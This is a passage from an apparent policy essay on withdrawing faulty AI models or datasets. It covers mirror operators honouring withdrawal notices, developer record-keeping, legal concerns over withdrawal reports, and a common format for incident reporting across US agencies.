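Mirror operators could act on the notices each time they copy a registry and publish the date of their last check. If an operator refused, a registry could stop supplying the mirror, although some mirrors might then copy from another mirror.

Developers have information that outsiders lack. They can keep file hashes, training records and a way to contact the people who download their work, and they can take responsibility for the cause and consequences when their product fails. Some may hesitate to record their reasons for a withdrawal because they fear lawsuits. Luccioni and colleagues accept that a report may have to leave out legal details. They also point out that if a company publicly promises to follow their framework, United States regulators can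 generally hold it to that promise under laws against deceptive practices.

Public bodies could agree on one format before they create more reporting requirements. According to Wei and Heim, 22 US federal agencies already have at least 45 requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, and some of these requirements overlap. A common format would let a company report once and let others combine the reports.

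Some incidents will have no willing owner, because the author is a criminal and hundreds of strangers have the copies. In those cases, a public body could take over the record and pay two teams to search separately for the remaining copies.
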